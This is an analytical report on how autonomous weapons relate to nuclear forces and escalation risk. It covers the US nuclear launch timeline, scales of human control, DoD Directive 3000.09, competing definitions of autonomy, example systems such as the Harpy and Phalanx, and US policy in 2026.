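# Autonomous weapons and nuclear forces: degrees of human control and the risk of escalation

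## How force is ordered in conventional and nuclear operations

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Nuclear forces are the warheads, missiles, submarines and aircraft with which nine states can carry out a nuclear attack, along with the sensors and command posts that support them. The two subjects overlap because conventional and nuclear forces belong to the same states and sometimes depend on the same radars and satellites, so a conventional war can become nuclear. Judging how autonomy affects that risk requires knowing how an order to use force comes about in an ordinary air strike and in a nuclear launch.

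### The steps in using force

In every attack, a person or machine has to detect an object, identify it, select it from among the possible targets, decide to attack it, engage it (release a weapon and bring it to the target) and assess the damage. US forces use a similar list for targets that appear at short notice: find, fix (determine the location), track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) set out these steps in their targeting doctrine, and officers call the sequence the kill chain.

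A fast chain from identification to strike acts on a mistaken report as efficiently as on a correct one. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives a timed example. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber turned towards the place, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. Those final twelve minutes went as planned, but the identification was wrong or out of date, since US troops captured Hussein alive that December.

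The doctrinal list is a little too coarse for questions about human control. O'Reilly's *The Cyber Kill Chain*, a textbook account of the list, groups choosing a weapon, weighing risk and planning the attack under "target". Selecting an object and deciding to attack it need separate names, because a person may approve an attack on an object that software selected.

A machine can perform any one of these tasks while people perform the rest. An infrared satellite detects a rocket plume without anyone watching. Image-recognition software can identify a vehicle in drone footage, an officer can decide to strike it, and a missile can then steer itself to the vehicle. A soldier can also find the target by eye, fire, and leave the rest to the weapon. Describing a force as "automated" or "under human control" is therefore of little use without specifying the task.

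### The parts of a nuclear force

The warhead is the nuclear explosive, and the delivery vehicle is the missile or aircraft that carries it. Arms control treaties count them separately because one missile can carry several warheads. New START, the last treaty restricting US and Russian strategic forces, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles until 5 February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The treaty counted each submarine-launched missile, rather than the submarine, as a delivery vehicle.

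The United States has three kinds of nuclear delivery vehicle: Minuteman III missiles in silos, Trident II missiles on Ohio-class submarines, and bombers with cruise missiles or gravity bombs (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Silos have fixed, known positions, while submarines on patrol are very hard to find. Bombers can leave their bases before an attack arrives, but the United States does not keep them on alert, so only the silos and the submarines on patrol can fire at very short notice. Some smaller aircraft are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

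Satellites, radars and software provide early warning by detecting and assessing a missile attack. Satellites pick up the heat of the rocket motors soon after launch, and ground radars later track the missiles in mid-flight. US practice is to seek confirmation from two sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, a rule officially called "dual phenomenology" (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2025). The rule guards against a fault in one type of sensor, but it delays confirmation until the missiles come within the radars' view.

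Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state receives warning of nuclear attack and decides on, orders and prevents nuclear use. The American system has more than 250 components, which different services added over decades. Cortino and Murphy list the Pentagon's five functions for it: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the force, and managing it (training, deployment, maintenance). They also describe the "always/never" requirement that makes NC3 hard to build. A valid presidential order must always get through, even after an attack, and no weapon may ever go off without one. Measures that serve one half of this requirement can harm the other. For example, an extra lock on a warhead makes unauthorised use less likely but a valid order slightly more likely to fail.

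In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a policy that the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* dates to 1948. A Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority describes the procedure. A military aide stays close to the president with a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president picks a plan, proves his identity with codes from a card and gives the order to the Pentagon and US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces. They pass it to the crews. Senior officers advise the president and may question whether an order is lawful, but neither they nor Congress can overrule it.

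Nuclear operations involve the same steps as the Baghdad strike, but in a different order. Planners choose most of the targets long before any crisis, and the president chooses among the packages they prepare. Machines do most of the detection, crews use machine output to identify what was detected, and one person who sees almost none of the raw evidence makes the decision.

### The timeline of a missile attack

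A missile launched from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) breaks down those minutes for a case in which the president wants to fire U.S. silo-based missiles before the attack destroys them.

| Minutes after launch | Event | Who or what performs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection of the rocket plume | Infrared satellites |
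| 4 | First report of confidence that the threat is real | Warning crews |
| 4–9 | Call to the president and any advisers within reach | Command centres |
| 9–10 | Briefing on the threat and the options | Head of Strategic Command |
| 10–15 | Radar confirmation, new predictions of impact points | Radars, computers, warning crews |
| 10–17 | Deliberation | President |
| 17–17.5 | Choice of an option, check of identity codes | President and Pentagon war room |
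| 18–20 | Formatting and transmission of the launch order | Pentagon war room |
| 20–22 | Check of the order, targeting, unlocking, launch signal | Missile crews |
| 22–27 | Departure of the silo missiles | Missiles, in a programmed sequence |
| 27–30 | Arrival of the first warheads | Russian missiles |

The briefing ends ten minutes into the thirty-minute window, and the president must give the order about thirteen minutes before the window closes, which leaves seven minutes to decide. Radar confirmation arrives during those seven minutes, so the president starts deliberating with only the satellite data.

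Other estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives two to three minutes at best. The Congressional Research Service reports less than ten, and an issue brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, gives at most twelve. Nobody has measured this time. The estimates seem to differ because they make different assumptions about how long crews take to rule out a false alarm and how late an order can still work. For example, the issue brief allows two minutes to launch silo missiles, while Blair allows almost five between the president's decision and the first launch. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "a few minutes".

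Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study requested by Congress, argue that such a timeline does not commit a president to launching, because a president can always decline and wait for more information. They also consider a massive surprise attack on the silos the least likely of the cases in which a president would face an urgent nuclear decision. The most likely, in their view, is that an opponent has already used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, and there the pressure would build over hours or days. This seems right, and it puts the typical nuclear decision in the middle of a conventional war, with sensors already damaged and both sides' weapons already in action. The command system still has to be fast enough for the half-hour case.

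Missiles from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half the time. By Blair's figures, detection, assessment and briefing take ten minutes, and the first launch comes about five minutes after the decision, so a fifteen-minute flight would leave the president no time to decide. Crews could presumably hurry some steps, but hardly enough to give the president time to think. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines would probably escape detection, so the first warning would be the explosion. Of the threats to decision time, Chambers and colleagues worry most about an attack of this sort on the capital, because it threatens the person who decides.

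A state can also plan to ride out the attack, absorbing it and replying afterwards. The thirty minutes then matter much less. Its leaders can wait to see whether warheads arrive, how many, and from whom, but they need weapons that survive and a way to get orders to them. Even in Blair's scenario, only the American silo missiles have to be launched quickly. The submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already landed, and bombers based in the United States release their weapons after eight to twelve hours.

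### Second strike, launch on warning and crisis stability

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. It depends on which weapons would survive that attack, so one submarine that an opponent cannot find provides more of it than a thousand missiles that the opponent can destroy on the ground.

Launch on warning means launching nuclear forces after an attack is detected and before its warheads arrive. Officials also use the term "launch under attack", sometimes distinguishing it from launch on warning. The National Security Archive (2019) published a 1968 history in which Strategic Air Command, then the home of US bombers and land-based missiles, suggested firing on warning as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. It also published a critique from the Carter administration that a president could decide within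 minutes but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." The United States has kept the option ever since, while stating that it does not rely on it.

Chambers and colleagues defend the option to launch silo missiles within minutes. Without it, they argue, an attacker might hope to destroy the missiles on the ground and leave the United States with a small force and no choice but to give in. Critics answer that a president who could not launch in haste would have to wait for better information, which removes the danger of starting a war over a false warning. The defenders reply that submarines make American retaliation certain, so no president would feel much pressure to launch the missiles early. That is a good argument, but it weakens their first one, because if the submarines already guarantee retaliation, a quick silo launch probably adds little deterrence.

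Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that waiting will disarm it. It can depend on hardware alone. Suppose two states each have 100 silo missiles with three warheads per missile, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. The side that strikes first uses 200 warheads, or 67 missiles, to destroy all 100 of the opponent's silos and has 33 missiles left. Both sides know that whichever one waits will lose all its missiles. If each missile carries only one warhead, a first strike with all 100 missiles destroys 50 silos, leaving the attacker with no missiles and the victim with 50. The United States reduced its silo missiles to one warhead each, partly to make them less attractive targets.

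Submarines at sea add to stability in the same way, because a first strike on the silos would not damage them. But surviving weapons are little use if orders cannot reach them. A president who believed the command system would fail in the first minutes of an attack might feel pressure to launch even if every submarine were safe. Crisis stability depends on such beliefs as much as on the actual state of the hardware.

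### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation here means the step from conventional to nuclear war, or from a smaller nuclear exchange to a larger one. It is deliberate when a government intends it. For example, a state losing a conventional war might explode one nuclear weapon to frighten its opponent into stopping.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when an attacker acts deliberately but does not foresee how the act will affect the opponent. For example, an air force might bomb a radar to clear a path for its aircraft. If the opponent also uses that radar to watch for nuclear missiles, its government may conclude that a nuclear strike is on its way.

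Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody intended. Blair says he knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. If crews had carried it out, the resulting war would have been accidental.

Autonomous weapons make it harder to distinguish inadvertent from accidental escalation. If a commander activates a drone and it attacks something he never had in mind, the escalation is inadvertent if the drone worked as designed, because he acted intentionally but misjudged the effect, and accidental if a sensor failed. The opponent usually cannot tell which happened and may well think the attack was deliberate.

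No machine launches a nuclear weapon in any of these examples. The practice order could have led crews to fire without any decision by the president, but in the other cases the human at the top of the chain still decides, based on sensor data and what conventional forces have already done. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, worries more about these influences on the decision than about automated launch, which he thinks governments understand well and can forbid fairly easily. Software in an ordinary surveillance system or a conventional weapon can shape a leader's picture of events without the leader knowing that it played any part. The question is therefore whether autonomy in one part of a force can bring about nuclear use when a human still makes the nuclear decision.

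## Degrees of human control over weapons

Tracing how autonomy in one part of a force affects a decision elsewhere requires first stating how much of an attack a machine performs and what people still do. Soldiers and commentators usually describe this by where a human stands in relation to a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a weapon senses its surroundings, a person or machine decides, and the weapon acts.

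A human is in the loop if someone must approve each engagement, as when a drone pilot watches the video feed and releases the missile. A human is on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. Many warships carry guns that work this way against incoming missiles. A human is out of the loop if nobody can approve or stop the attack once the weapon is active, as with buried mines, the oldest example.

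These terms are adequate as a first description, but they leave out how much time a person has to intervene. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the last two kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds. If the officer supervising the ship's gun needs ten seconds to work out that it is tracking the wrong object, he is nominally on the loop but cannot intervene in time.

Whether a weapon has a human in the loop also depends on where the loop begins. A person launches every missile, so every weapon has a human in the loop if it begins at headquarters, but hardly any do if it begins in the last second before impact. People who disagree about whether a certain drone is autonomous are often disagreeing about which part of the attack to count. A machine can also take over single steps of an attack, so a person can be in the loop for one step and absent from the others.

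### Scales of autonomy

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2015 paper by the American defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz for the Center for a New American Security, argues that people call a machine autonomous for three different reasons. They may be referring to the relationship between human and machine, which terms such as "human in the loop" describe. They may mean that the machine is complex, more like a self-driving car than a thermostat. Or they may be referring to which decision the machine has taken over.

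These dimensions vary independently. A pressure-plate mine is a very simple machine, yet it takes over the decision to use lethal force, and nobody approves or supervises its explosion. Software that pulls a fighter out of a dive when the pilot has blacked out is far more complex and also acts without approval, but it makes no decision about force. Image-recognition software that proposes targets to an officer may be even more complex, but it does not release weapons.

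A more sophisticated weapon isn't necessarily one over which people have less control. But complexity also affects how well a commander can foresee what the weapon will do after activating it. Not every autonomous weapon relies on artificial intelligence, as the Turkish news outlet Anews noted in a 2026 explainer, but AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

Engineers had a finer scale for the human-machine relationship decades earlier. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the wording that later engineers generally use, it has ten levels, and the loop terms fit onto it roughly like this:

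| Level | What the computer does | Human's place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does everything | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
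| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | On the loop for the next action only |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own rules call for it | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | Out of the loop |

The label "in the loop" covers half the scale. At level 2, an officer sees every vehicle the sensors found and picks one. At level 5, he sees only one vehicle and a button to approve the strike, and he cannot tell what the software left out. If the officer does nothing, because he is busy, confused or dead, a weapon at level 5 holds its fire, while a weapon at level 6 shoots.

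The numbers only rank the levels, and some steps matter more than others. Moving from 5 to 6 means that a person must act to stop an attack rather than to approve it, while moving from 8 to 9 only affects what the operator is told afterwards. The scale also rates one task at a time. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four tasks separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An air-defence battery could then score 10 for tracking aircraft and 5 for firing at them. For weapons, separate ratings are much more informative than one overall number, and they match the steps of an attack.

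### The American directive

Governments must decide whether a weapon counts as autonomous, because their rules apply to some weapons and not to others. The United States has made the most detailed official attempt to define the category. According to the Congressional Research Service, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 without changing its core, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

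Under the revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Each part of this matters:

- "Once activated" means that switching the weapon on does not count as intervention. A commander who launches a drone into an area has not selected its target.
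- "Can" makes the test one of capability. A weapon that is able to choose its own targets meets it even if an operator happens to choose them today.
- "Select and engage" requires both. Software that selects but cannot fire falls outside, and so does a missile that flies itself to a target someone else selected.
- "Operator" replaced "human operator", the 2012 wording that the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time. The deletion looks ominous but changes nothing, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

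The Pentagon defines an operator-supervised system as an autonomous weapon that a person can stop. It therefore counts weapons with a human on the loop as autonomous, whereas everyday usage tends to place them between human control and autonomy. The operator must be able to end the engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur," so a system whose supervisor can only watch doesn't meet the definition.

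A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can search for, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target.

A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of tank. This distinction is harder to apply after a weapon has been in flight for twenty minutes. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law journal Just Security, gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation its scouts have just found. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. The directive does not specify whether drones that then hunt for individual tanks in the area are still attacking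 the group the commander selected. The commander's selection seems to constrain the attack less as the tanks disperse, because the drones increasingly have to determine without human input which tanks belonged to the group.

The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous ones by what it intends them to do. A drone that can pick its own targets, but which its owner intends to use only against targets an operator picks, fits both definitions. In practice the category depends on the Pentagon's intention, since a weapon needs no special approval as autonomous if the Pentagon does not intend it to work that way in any mode. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can reportedly find and track targets and carry out a whole mission, and Anduril markets them as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve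 each attack, which puts the operator in the loop and makes the drone semi-autonomous as used. Commanders need approval to change such a weapon's role, and this rule may be all that separates the two categories.

### What the Pentagon requires

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

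An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, or else breaks off or asks an operator for more input. They also check how the design limits the risk to anything that isn't a target. If an approved weapon gets substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, it must go through both reviews again.

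Several kinds of weapon skip this process:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attack, so long as they select equipment rather than people as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers.

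The deputy secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions or cyber weapons.

Nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels of human judgment". The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings. This argument has some merit. Requiring a person to approve every shot would rule out defending a ship against a salvo of missiles, when a delay of seconds could kill the crew, and an empty stretch of ocean has few bystanders for the rule to protect.

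Critics want "meaningful human control", which they consider stronger, though it is hardly more precise. Their better complaint is that nobody can tell what the American standard forbids. Its limits on time and area do rule out some things, such as a weapon that strays beyond the area its commander intended. But the directive does not specify how much the commander must know about what is in that area before he sends the weapon there, and the value of his judgment depends mostly on that knowledge.

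Under the directive, no offensive fully autonomous weapon may enter service without the senior review or a waiver. *Just Security* goes further than the text supports in reading this to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any such weapon. The Pentagon discloses little about which weapons it reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily find out whether any has passed.

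### One weapon under four definitions

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. Israel has had it since the early 1990s. It detects radar signals and dives on the transmitter. Its operators choose the search area and the kind of radar to attack, but usually not the individual radar.

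The Harpy is autonomous under the American definition, since it selects and engages a target after launch. But its classification also depends on how the crew uses it. The directive counts a homing munition as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that the seeker will find only the selected target when it switches on. If the crew knows of one enemy radar on a small island and sends the Harpy there for ten minutes, the same weapon is arguably semi-autonomous.

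In its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, calls a weapon autonomous if it performs the critical functions of selecting a target and applying force to it without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, exactly what the weapon will hit, where or when. The Harpy clearly fits this definition. Its target profile is a type of radar signal, and the time and place of the strike depend on which transmitter comes on first.

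A United Nations group of government experts has worked on a text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms. Its draft of November 2024 described an integrated combination of weapons and technical components that can identify and/or select a target, and engage it, without intervention by a human user in those tasks. The Harpy also fits this description. The "or" might make the category quite broad, because an ordinary homing missile also identifies the ship it is about to hit, even when a person selected that ship. By the treaty conference of November 2026, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding.

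China's definition is by far the narrowest. In a 2018 paper to the same group, China listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon. It must be lethal, work without human intervention or control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from its surroundings in ways that go beyond what people expect. The Harpy fails at least two of these tests because it attacks only radars and does not learn.

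| Definition | What the machine must do | What else the definition requires | The Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Select and engage targets once activated | Nothing; force can be non-lethal | Autonomous, unless the crew aims it at one known radar |
| Red Cross, 2021 | Select targets and apply force to them | A trigger from sensors and a general target profile | Autonomous |
| UN experts' draft, 2024 | Identify and/or select a target, and engage it | A lethal system | Autonomous |
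| China, 2018 | Carry out the whole task without human control | Lethal, unstoppable, indiscriminate and self-learning | Not autonomous |

It is hard to see why any military would want a weapon with all five features in China's definition, since its own soldiers would be among the likely victims, so a ban on such weapons would require a government to give up almost nothing. The narrow definition could still serve to single out the worst cases for a ban and leave the rest to lighter rules, and in 2022 China did distinguish "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. With definitions this far apart, two governments can both support a ban on autonomous weapons without agreeing on anything about the weapons they own.

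### Mines, missiles and air defence

Land mines are an old weapon that may count as autonomous. They act without a human when something around them sets them off, so they seem to fit the Red Cross's definition. They fit the American definition less well, because the Pentagon defines target selection as *identifying* a target, and a pressure plate identifies nothing; it reacts to a child as it does to a soldier. Some sea mines fit the American definition better. The American Captor mine of the Cold War listened for submarines and released a torpedo at them, which looks very much like selecting and engaging targets. The Pentagon avoids the question by leaving all mines out of its directive, perhaps because mines already have their own treaties, but the exclusion does not show how much control anyone has over them.

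A homing missile contains far more machinery than a mine, yet it is only semi-autonomous, because somebody selected the target ship before launch. If a fishing boat drifts into the small patch of sea that the missile's seeker scans at the end of its flight, the missile may hit the boat, which no human selected. The Pentagon calls this an "unintended engagement", and the missile still counts as semi-autonomous.

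That missile differs from a Harpy in how widely and how long it searches. The machine has far more to choose from when its seeker scans thousands of square kilometres for hours than when it scans a few square kilometres for half a minute. Somewhere between these two cases, the human stops selecting a target and starts selecting an area, but there is no natural place to draw the line. A commander's knowledge of what is inside the area seems a better guide to the degree of human control than the type of weapon.

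Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy mounts on ships as a last defence. In automatic mode it detects approaching objects, uses their speed and course to determine whether they threaten the ship, and fires. Patriot, a ground-based system that launches missiles at aircraft and other missiles, has a similar automatic mode. A person watches each system and can stop it firing, so both are operator-supervised autonomous weapons, at about level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Both are normally exempt from the senior review because they defend people against sudden attack.

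Phalanx and Patriot are both supervised weapons, but Patriot poses a much greater risk to friendly aircraft. Phalanx covers a few kilometres around one ship, and almost anything that flies straight at a warship at missile speed is a missile. Patriot covers tens of kilometres of sky that friendly pilots also use, and its batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. The harm a supervised weapon can do depends heavily on what else is in range, which neither the loop terms nor the directive's categories reflect.

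### Drones that lose their link

Most drones depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. A drone's category can change in mid-flight depending on what it does after losing the link. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a target after the link failed, but they were semi-autonomous because the operator had already selected the target. The quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, are slightly harder to classify. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could correct their course without a signal and use onboard vision to identify and rank targets. If each drone stayed within the group its operator had chosen, it was also semi-autonomous.

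A drone that loses its link and then looks for a new target is autonomous. The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, may have done this in Libya. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described attacks on convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection between operator and drone, and some analysts concluded that the weapon was fully autonomous. STM, its manufacturer, disputes this and says a human operator performs the strikes. Battlefield evidence often cannot show whether a drone chose its own target, because the wreckage would probably look much the same if it had followed its last order.

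The Russian V2U, which Ukraine's military intelligence described in 2025, is the strongest reported case of a drone that performs an entire attack alone, but accounts conflict on whether Russia has fielded full autonomy. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, states both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia the closest, and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The more cautious statement is safer because most public information about the V2U comes from Ukraine, the country it attacks.

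Jamming is a particular problem for supervised weapons because a human on the loop needs a working link to stop an attack. If the enemy cuts the link and the weapon carries on, the human is out of the loop. Under the directive, a weapon that can no longer keep to its commander's limits must break off or get new input from an operator. Without a link, it can only break off, so a military that expects constant jamming has an obvious reason to want weapons that can continue an attack on their own.

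### Software that proposes targets

An officer who approves each strike on a list drawn up by software is in the loop. The software is decision support, and a missile fired at an approved target is semi-autonomous, as long as approving a target counts as selecting it. Whether it should count depends on what the officer does. An officer who compares the list with other intelligence and removes half the entries is clearly selecting targets. If he instead approves a hundred entries in an hour, at 36 seconds each, the software has made nearly all the choices, yet the directive treats both cases alike.

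Bondar and Mande disagree with the directive's definition and would count as an autonomous weapon any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They argue that, by the directive's own logic, a weapon is autonomous because it selects and engages targets, whatever it consists of. In Ukraine, where they say drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions, battle-management software already merges sensor reports and coordinates the drones, and they expect it to select targets and order attacks before long. The software would then perform the function that the directive covers, while the drone would only deliver the explosive.

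Rules on autonomous weapons can miss a system whose parts together do what an autonomous weapon does. For example, software might pick a target and send its coordinates to an ordinary missile, with no human in between. The missile falls outside the rules because it did not select the target, and the software does because it carries no explosive and could be described as a planning tool.

However, the gap may be smaller than it looks. The directive covers weapon *systems*, which the Pentagon's dictionary defines as weapons together with the related equipment they need to work. On that reading, the software and the missile are already a single autonomous system, and the UN draft's phrase "integrated combination" supports this reading. The Pentagon could settle this by adding a clarifying sentence. *Just Security* similarly recommends an update to cover networks of connected weapons, not a wholesale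 change.

A more serious objection is that the directive would cover too much. Bondar and Mande add that it would then apply to any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which goes far beyond their definition. A program that sorts satellite photographs or schedules fuel deliveries can lead to a kill. If all such programs count as weapons, three senior officials would have to review a large part of the Pentagon's software, or more likely the review would become a formality. Their own definition is too narrow, because it leaves out software whose proposals a human approves, which is the most widely used kind.

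In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee backed a provision to extend the directive's guidelines to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force, including planning software, without calling it a weapon. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said that human planning staffs contain many specialists who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but worried that the restrictions would not loosen quickly enough as the software improved. Separate rules for advice and for autonomous attack seem better, because the two go wrong in different ways. People can reject bad advice if they have the time and knowledge to recognise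 it, and rules for advisory software should protect both.

### US policy in 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update must fit a policy that calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to deployment, but also for AI that people can monitor and correct. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new text would keep autonomous weapons, and software that recommends targets, from causing attacks on American troops. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, and so whether the 2023 definitions have changed.

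The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to specify what human judgment requires. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that would require systems to let operators supervise them and intervene, have a fail-safe that returns control to a person, and keep records of how they selected targets. Under a strict reading, these rules would require a human on the loop and prohibit a weapon like the Harpy from operating once it is out of contact. But the committee may not have intended that reading, since it also urges the Pentagon in the same draft to "maximize uses" of the technology.

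US military doctrine points towards less human involvement. In June 2026 Bloomberg News reported on a revision of the US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon had approved in April without announcing it. The latest public edition is from 2018. A new chapter on the future describes current systems as having a human in the loop, "in which a human initiates actions", and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require completely autonomous systems. Elsewhere the document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for the results.

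The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. Both accounts can be true, since the chapter is a forecast and the reply describes the present. But Phalanx selects and strikes targets in automatic mode, so the reply is accurate only if Phalanx does not count as an AI technology and its shots do not count as critical operational decisions. The doctrine does not authorise any particular weapon, and an autonomous one would still have to pass the senior review, but it shows what planners expect. The Pentagon is building an organisation to match, and wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

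The table sorts the main cases by which steps the machine performs and what the human does. The last column shows how the 2023 directive applies to each case.

| System | Steps the machine performs | What the human does | Human's place | US category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-plate land mine | Reacts to contact and explodes | Chooses the place and arms it | Out of the loop | Not covered |
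| Homing missile fired at one ship | Finds the ship again and steers to it | Selects the ship and decides to attack | In the loop until launch | Semi-autonomous |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Detects, identifies, selects, decides, engages | Switches on the mode, watches, can stop it | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Patriot, automatic mode | Detects, identifies, selects, decides, engages | Switches on the mode, watches, can stop it | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
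| Harpy searching an area | Detects, identifies, selects, decides, engages | Chooses the area and type of radar | Out of the loop after launch | Autonomous |
| Drone that loses its link after target selection | Tracks and engages | Selects the target and decides to attack | In the loop until the link fails | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that looks for a new target after losing its link | Detects, identifies, selects, decides, engages | Launches it | Out of the loop once the link fails | Autonomous |
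| Software that proposes targets | Detects, identifies, proposes a selection | Approves or rejects, then orders the strike | In the loop | Not a weapon system by itself |
| Software that orders strikes without approval | Detects, identifies, selects, decides | Switches it on, may watch | On or out of the loop | Disputed; autonomous if the software and weapon count as one system |

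## Where nuclear forces stand on the scale of autonomy

A nuclear force has no single place on the scale of autonomy because humans control some of its tasks more than others. A computer steers a nuclear missile for its entire flight, but in the United States only the president can order the launch. Each task therefore needs its own rating: early warning, attack assessment, planning and targeting, authorization, transmission of the order, launch, and flight to the target. Most of the public detail about these tasks concerns American forces.

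### From warning to decision

Early warning is the most automated task before launch. Software picks out possible missiles in the sensor data, tracks them and alerts the crews on duty. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls the existing systems semi-automated. *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020) notes that launch-detection radars already used automation when the Pentagon began planning its current overhaul of NC3. The nuclear warning system can only alert people, whereas a Patriot battery, which is a conventional air defence with similar sensors, can fire at what it detects when in automatic mode.

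Attack assessment means judging whether the tracked objects are a real attack, how large it is and where it will land. Computers predict the impact points, while crews compare the sources and report how confident they are. Software can make it hard to tell what was detected from what was inferred. During a Soviet false alarm in 1983, the screen displayed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had only measured a flash. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a display reporting the flash itself would reduce automation bias, because the officer could see how much of the alarm was inference. However, the officer would need more time to interpret such a display.

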